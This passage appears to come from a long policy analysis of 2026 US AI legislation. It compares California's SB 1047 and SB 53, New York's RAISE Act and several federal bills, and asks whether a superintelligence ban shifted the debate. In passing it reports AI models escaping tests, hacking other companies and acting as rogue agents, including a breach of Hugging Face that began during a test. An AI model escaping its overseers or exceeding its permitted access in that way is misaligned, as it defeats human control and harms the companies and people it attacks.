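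No one seems to have measured whether the episode hurt other campaigners. The experiments on radical tactics have produced conflicting results on whether such behaviour helps or hurts moderates. Sanders still quoted the superintelligence statement in his March bill, four months after the threat. But he is among the politicians least likely to be put off by such an association, so his example is weak evidence of how a cautious Republican would react.

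Axios noted that Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, have found common cause against data centers. Their alliance could keep the campaign from looking left-wing, but it could also make moderates in both parties uneasy. The effect will depend partly on who sponsors the next version of the ban.

### What the order of events can establish

The strongest conclusions are that Coxon's resignation did not cause the ban, and that the ban did not cause the training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic, the July warning from industry scientists or Steinhauser's call for a treaty, all of which came before the ban.

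Dates don't show whether the ban influenced the later cases. Anthropic told investors on October 26 that it had "recently" chosen to delay its next model, so the decision could have followed the ban, the Hugging Face attack, Coxon's departure or its own security review. Amodei's September essay is also weak evidence of the ban's influence if the summer's incidents had already made such an essay likely. Suppose those incidents alone gave it an 80% chance of appearing, and the ban would have raised that to 90% if it had any influence. Someone who began with an even chance that the ban had influence should, after seeing the essay, put it at about 53%.

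The 2023 letter is harder to assess because its effects could be slow and indirect. It may have made "pause" familiar enough for companies to use without embarrassment three years later, or it may equally have led executives to spend those years arguing against one, as Amodei still did in September. The only documentable influence of the letter and the 2025 statement is on the text of Sanders's March bill, which Congress has not passed.

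Better evidence probably exists inside the companies. A draft of Amodei's essay dated August would nearly rule out the ban as its cause, while messages from early September about how to answer Sanders would be strong evidence that the ban was the cause. Minutes of the discussions about pacing that Altman mentioned would help answer the same question about OpenAI. Legislative staff could say whether they wrote or strengthened a moderate bill to offer an alternative to a ban.

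## AI bills that were weakened, revised or passed

Legislative staff seldom discuss such decisions in public, but anyone can compare successive versions of a bill to see which demands remained. The closest comparison comes from California, where state senator Scott Wiener wrote a strict AI safety bill that failed in 2024 and a milder one that became law a year later.

### California's two bills

Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, passed the legislature in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. He signed the second, SB 53, on September 29, 2025.

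| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million | Developers above the same computing threshold, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Write it, follow it and publish a redacted copy | Write it, follow it and publish it |
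| Dangerous models | Reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, and no release if the risk is unreasonable | No equivalent |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down fully | No equivalent |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
| New regulator | A Board of Frontier Models | None |
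| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 kept SB 1047's safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections, and TechBriefly's *California enacts Transparency in Frontier AI Act SB 53* (2025) describes them as the substance of the new law. Wiener dropped every rule that would have let the state call a model too dangerous to release. A developer can comply with SB 53 by writing an undemanding plan and following it, whereas under SB 1047 it would still have had to take reasonable care. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing to train, a first violation could have brought a $100 million penalty under SB 1047, while the maximum under SB 53 is $1 million.

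SB 53 added a requirement that developers publish a report with each new frontier model. The largest developers must also send California summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

SB 1047 was ambitious but, unlike the superintelligence ban, attainable. It required "reasonable care", an ordinary legal standard, and needed only the governor's signature to become law. The California case therefore shows what happens after a strong bill narrowly fails, which may not hold for a bill that never had a chance.

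The interpretation most favourable to Wiener is that SB 1047 made SB 53 possible. In his veto message, Newsom accepted that the state needed safety rules before a catastrophe happened, but objected that SB 1047 singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them, and could give the public a false sense of security. On the day of the veto, he also announced that a group of experts would advise him. The group probably would not have existed without SB 1047. Its report, in June 2025, recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and Wiener built SB 53 around it.

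The link between SB 1047 and SB 53 is better documented than any involving the superintelligence ban, but it arose because the governor needed an alternative after rejecting SB 1047. It doesn't show that SB 53 looked milder to legislators because they remembered the earlier bill.

Companies' practices had also changed. In May 2024, before the veto, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on such frameworks, even as the federal government turned against state regulation. SB 53 mostly required the largest developers to do what they had already said they would do, and it might have passed for that reason alone.

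The second reading is that SB 1047 delayed California's transparency law by a year. If Wiener had asked for SB 53 in 2024, developers might have been reporting incidents from 2025 rather than 2026. Whether the attempt was worth the delay depends on its chance of success. As an invented example, suppose a transparency law produces 1 unit of benefit a year and a law like SB 1047 produces 3. Over five years, taking the milder law at once yields 5. Trying for the stronger one yields 15 if it succeeds, and 4 if it fails and the milder law follows a year later. The attempt is then worth making if its chance of success is above about 9%. If failure also halved the chance of ever getting the milder law, the threshold would rise to about 23%. Wiener's bill may well have had that chance in August 2024, though nobody outside Newsom's office knows how open the governor was to signing it.

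A third interpretation is that SB 1047 hardened the opposition. In August 2025 a group of investors and executives, including the firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund called Leading the Future with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws. A company that had just spent heavily to fight one bill in California had a reason to prepare for the next. But the fund appeared almost a year after the veto of SB 1047, when several other states were considering AI bills. Any hardening also wasn't enough to stop SB 53, which met weaker resistance. Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only guarded approval after amendments, endorsed SB 53. OpenAI and Meta, which had both opposed SB 1047, mildly welcomed SB 53 after Newsom signed it.

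The first reading has the most direct evidence, and the second is compatible with the first. SB 1047 probably helped produce SB 53, and a milder bill in 2024 might have produced something similar sooner.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after the legislature agreed to rewrite much of it along the lines of SB 53. The version Peter Salib had defended would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of disaster, but the rewrite removed that rule. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect in January 2027.

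The final law is still stricter than California's in two ways. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days, and the December agreement with Hochul added an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The 72-hour deadline came from the bill that legislators had passed in June 2025, so the stronger opening had a modest effect on the final text. California's milder law had a larger effect. It served as an anchor, as a radical demand can, by giving Hochul a finished alternative that the industry had already accepted.

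Salib had warned that rejecting RAISE would lead to a worse law or none. Hochul instead approved a weaker version of the bill, and the state also gained a regulator it could build on. In July 2026, Illinois went further by requiring annual audits. SB 1047 had included that requirement, and Wiener put it in an early version of SB 53, starting in 2030, but later dropped it.

### The ten-year ban on state AI laws

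Opponents of state regulation made an extreme demand of their own in May 2025, when House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to a large budget bill. The bill passed the House by one vote. The ban came with no federal safety rules to replace the state ones. Senate supporters then tied it to federal broadband money. When that didn't win enough support, Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt laws on subjects such as child safety. Blackburn abandoned the compromise almost immediately, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

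The opposition was less complete than the vote suggests. Cruz voted for removal once he had lost, and several senators who disliked this ban, including Blackburn, were willing to override state laws on other terms. In December 2025, a week or so after President Trump ordered his administration to act against state AI laws, she proposed writing his order into law. Her office's *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presents her plan as a single national rulebook that would also protect children and creators, in place of what she called "AI amnesty".

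Trump's order gave the ban's backers some of what Congress had refused them. It directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to withhold part of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states whose laws it considered onerous. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected, and the effort had stalled by June.

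That month Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft. For three years, it would have blocked state rules on how companies build AI, while leaving states free to regulate how people use it. In return, large developers would have had to publish safety plans and admit licensed auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

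In 2025 the industry's allies asked Congress to block state AI laws and offered nothing in return. A year later, the draft paired the same concession with audits. Someone who believes in anchoring could point out that three years looks short after ten, and that a Democrat now backed the idea. Some safety advocates still found the draft inadequate. Bullock called it the best federal framework for frontier AI so far, but thought its effect on state laws made it worse than no law.

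The proposed ten-year ban also failed to stop states from passing AI laws. Since the 99–1 vote, California, New York and Illinois have all passed frontier AI laws, and Congress has not overridden any of them. Those states might have acted even if the ban had never been proposed. The ban's history looks more like an opening offer that the other side rejected, followed by a series of better offers, than a successful attempt to make a smaller demand seem reasonable.

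### Congress in 2026

The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act both date from July 23, six weeks before Sanders and Casar announced the superintelligence ban, so the ban can't have prompted either bill. It might be why later texts were stronger, which is why it matters when each provision first appeared.

| Date in 2026 | Bill or draft | Power over a dangerous model | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
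| June 4 | Great American AI Act draft | Fines and court injunctions for breaking the rules | Blocks state rules on AI development for three years |
| July 23 | FRONTIER Act | Suspension for 45 or 90 days | Blocks new state rules on audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk |
| *September 3* | *Superintelligence ban announced* | | |
| Mid-September | Senate draft | Blocking unsafe models | Overrides state AI laws |
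| October | Anthropic's draft | Suspension by a federal judge | Overrides certain state laws |
| *November 3* | *Democrats win both houses* | | |
| November 19 | Revised FRONTIER Act | Blocking dangerous models | Overrides only weaker state laws |
| November 19 | SAFE AI Act outline | Blocking release, and limits on how fast abilities grow | Keeps stronger state laws |
| December 3 | MONITOR Act | No release without approval | Keeps stronger state laws |

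The original FRONTIER Act was already stronger than the June draft in one important way. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the commerce secretary could halt the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. Willful violations would be a crime. The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to retain an outside organisation to assess them continuously. That organisation would have 72 hours to refer any imminent catastrophic risk it found to the secretary.

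The bill allows a developer's precautions to be imperfect, as long as they are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That test is vague, but a company can meet it, whereas no company could keep a promise that a model will never deceive anyone.

Between June and July, after seven weeks of gathering comments, the sponsors also narrowed the override of state laws and reduced the audits from twice a year to once. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the safety group ARI welcomed the new version but still objected to the override and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. The July text reflects some of this ordinary pressure for specific changes.

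The Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Homeland Security Department order a company to slow or shut down a system after a serious incident. Companies that defy an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu calls the bill common sense. Two years earlier, a shutdown requirement was among the more contested parts of SB 1047.

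The bill's limited scope matters more for safety than its fines do. It covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. It therefore might not have covered OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, which started inside a test of an unreleased model. OpenAI had disclosed that breach two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill.

Not all the bills became stronger after the ban's announcement. Eleven days later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were considering a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, but their draft would still have overridden state AI laws. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, the draft came from Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, who were revising a bill they had introduced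 in 2023. Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status* noted that they were already working on a catastrophic risk bill in July.

Bullock considered Anthropic's own draft, which the company showed to lawmakers in October, weaker than the FRONTIER Act. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and that it would have to ask a judge. This suggests that the ban had not frightened companies into making better offers. Anthropic's spokesperson said the draft reflected proposals the company had published earlier in the year.

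The clearest break came after the November election, when Trahan published a revised summary of FRONTIER on November 19. Under the new version, the bill would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build their successors. The election gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so Trahan no longer needed to agree to override stronger state laws to get a bill through a Republican House. That explains her change better than a ban she had already had eleven weeks to react to.

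Trahan's revision strengthened FRONTIER, but Obernolte, the Republican who co-wrote the original, had not signed on to the changes by early December. Hashim and colleagues rank the revised bill as the least prescriptive of the three current bills because it still sets no binding federal safety standards.

Strong measures were also proposed before 2026. In 2023, OpenAI itself called for licensing of powerful models. In autumn 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory federal testing before release, with daily fines for developers who refused, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is similar and would require approval before release. Hashim and colleagues see it as writing into law what the Trump administration was already doing.

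The SAFE AI Act draft contains arguably the most novel provision. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow, or how much computing and other resources they put into developing them. The office could also set a minimum level of human oversight, which would in effect let it forbid fully automated AI research. These powers overlap with the aims of a pause, but the draft uses the language of "pacing", which came from a July statement by AI company employees and from Amodei's September essay. The draft has nothing like the fixed threshold in Sanders's bill, above which development must stop.

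### What the sponsors say

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, includes statements from all three sponsors. Jacobs points to models that escape tests and hack other companies, and Don Beyer cites recent incidents and experts' warnings. Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor, says that companies should show they have done their homework and that Utah should be free to set its own safeguards. None of the three mentions superintelligence or the Sanders bill. If legislators were using the ban to make their own bills look moderate, some of them would probably say so, since it would be easy to tell voters that a bill stops short of a ban.

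Schiff wrote about the need for legislation in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), ten days after the ban's announcement. He cited warnings from experts and executives and the behaviour of rogue agents. He called independent monitors inside AI companies, which Amodei had proposed the day before, one of the most promising suggestions. When Rep. Jay Obernolte introduced FRONTIER in July, his office stressed a uniform national standard and clear rules for developers.

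The sponsors' silence doesn't prove that the ban had no influence. A cautious legislator may prefer not to give Sanders publicity, and voters can compare the bills themselves. Reporters did group the bills together. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, listed Kennedy's bill with the ban and a safety bill from Hawley, and reported that senators expected none of them to advance. Still, these sponsors didn't contrast their bills with the ban, which would have been easy to do if they wanted to benefit from the comparison.

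None of the three bills has become law, and their prospects depend on Republicans. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will be at least four short. Trump has repeatedly rejected new regulation, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. That would require every Democrat plus about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. The SAFE draft has one Republican sponsor. Even if it passed, most of its rules would start 18 months later.

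### Whether the pause has a moderate counterpart

In March 2026, after Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced their data center moratorium, Leicht argued that the radical flank effect couldn't help because nobody could benefit from it. The effect requires moderates who share the radicals' broad goal but want gentler means. Democratic senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman had instead rejected the moratorium's whole premise within hours, using phrases such as "idiocy" and "China First". Another Democrat, Elissa Slotkin, had an AI proposal, but Leicht thought it barely concerned the same problem.

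He expected worse to follow. He thought moderates who wanted to look friendly to growth could easily do so by condemning the pause, and any who borrowed from the radicals would repeat the popular complaints about jobs but drop the warnings of catastrophe. He also thought legislators in the middle would see the pause as unsophisticated because its support came from the left and right edges of both parties.

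This seems a fair description of March, but it was out of date by December. The SAFE draft shares the aim of slowing dangerous development but uses softer means, which is the relationship Leicht said was missing. The same is true of the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would have a federal office track how far AI systems can develop their successors. Rep. Whitesides's office says the bill responds directly to the July statement, in which more than 1,300 AI company employees, including chief executives, asked the government to help build the tools for pacing AI. More than two dozen House members from both parties have also joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus.

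His prediction about which concerns would survive was also wrong. The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from causes such as weapons, cyberattacks or a model that escapes its developer's control. He had expected moderates to drop those concerns and take up job losses instead, which the definition does not include.

But the moderates' arrival doesn't show that the radicals helped them. The Whitesides bill cites a statement by people inside the industry as its inspiration, and the SAFE sponsors cite incidents and experts. Leicht may have been wrong about whether moderates would appear but right that the pause did little for them. His main political forecast hasn't failed either, since no version of a pause has come close to passing. The sponsors of the main bills have shown no more interest in condemning the pause than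 in using it as a contrast.

### Small wins and large requests

Leicht's own plan starts with transparency, then adds audits and then targeted rules. In 2024 Trevor Levin, the forum writer quoted earlier as tlevin, made the general case for such small, lasting reforms, which he compared to a ratchet. His main example was a rule in President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order that made developers report on their most powerful models. With that rule in place, the government would have officials with the legal authority and experience to handle such information, and a later law could expand their powers instead of creating them. He also mentioned the farm lobby, which he thought had won its enormous subsidies by quietly making friends rather than making one huge demand.

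Levin worried about radical proposals because busy policymakers judge ideas quickly, by how credible their supporters seem. He regularly heard people in Washington mention the idea of bombing data centers, which they associated with a 2023 magazine article by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The idea sometimes seemed to make milder ones look reasonable, but people often took it as a sign that the whole movement was extreme or didn't understand politics.

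Another forum member replied that he had asked roughly 20 to 40 policymakers from outside the AI safety movement what annoyed them about meetings, and none had complained of ideas that were too radical. The closest complaint was about visitors who didn't understand why something couldn't happen yet, for instance because a particular committee had to approve it first. He concluded that policymakers stop welcoming groups that are uninformed, rude or unclear about what they want. Many officials were curious about the more speculative dangers.

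That testimony is useful, and more than most people in this argument have collected, but it is a limited test. Policymakers who find a group too radical may never agree to meet it, and those who do meet it may be too polite to say so to someone from the same movement. The question was also about meetings, whereas Levin was concerned about what legislators later support. Levin answered that the two kinds of failure go together, because a radical request usually needs more explanation and a more complicated procedure.

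A third participant, with long experience in Washington, disputed the premise that Congress rewards small requests. Congress passes fewer laws than it used to, and those it does pass tend to be very large or to combine many small proposals.

Later events partly support each of them. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so the reporting rule that Levin praised lasted little more than a year. But the AI office that the Commerce Department had set up in the same period survived under a new name, and it would set limits on companies under the SAFE draft. The state laws have built on one another much as Levin hoped. California required safety plans, and Illinois added audits. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) said that the June draft would turn the leading state laws on transparency, audits and whistleblowers into national standards.

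Congress has acted more as the third participant described. Obernolte and Trahan split their draft so that each committee could handle its own part. Saxena reported that 11 of the pieces cleared the House Science Committee in July, but that none had reached the floor by mid-September and Obernolte hoped to recombine them for a single vote. The bill on catastrophic risk was waiting in a different committee.

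The California sequence is also consistent with both sides' arguments, since the first small win came after a large request had failed. Levin conceded that the best arrangement might include groups of both kinds, and that if there were no time for reforms to accumulate, people should pursue the policy they think would work, even at a 2% chance. On a five-year horizon, he still preferred small wins. Amodei's warning that agents could overrun much of the internet within six to 12 months is a reason not to wait, but also a reason against a long fight over a bill that cannot pass.

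### Agreements that asked for little

Two agreements in autumn 2026 secured signatures with light demands, the opposite approach to the superintelligence ban. One was Trump's White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Altman, Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia signed in September. The Associated Press describes it as largely a set of voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, though it left room for later regulation. Trump called it "morally binding", according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*.

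The Accord came less than four weeks after the ban's announcement, and executives who feared harsher rules had a reason to sign something mild, as they did after the summer's incidents. The Accord is more than a gesture because the administration added a deadline in December, telling the companies to hire external auditors by the end of the month. Illinois's audits won't begin until at least a year after that. But the federal deadline, unlike the Illinois requirement, rests on a promise rather than a law, and people who agree to a modest request often fail to carry it out.

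Schiff told a conference in October that profits and competition would push companies to take risks regardless of what they had signed, and that a company that put safety first could fall behind. He introduced the MONITOR Act eight weeks later, so the Accord did not satisfy everyone who wanted a law.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on November 9, required similarly little. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents, without deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. Google and Meta had accepted Trump's Accord six weeks before, so the Paris Call's modest requirements can't explain their decision. Companies had more to gain from pleasing the American president,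 who could cut off access to a model with an export order, than from joining an agreement their own government hadn't joined.
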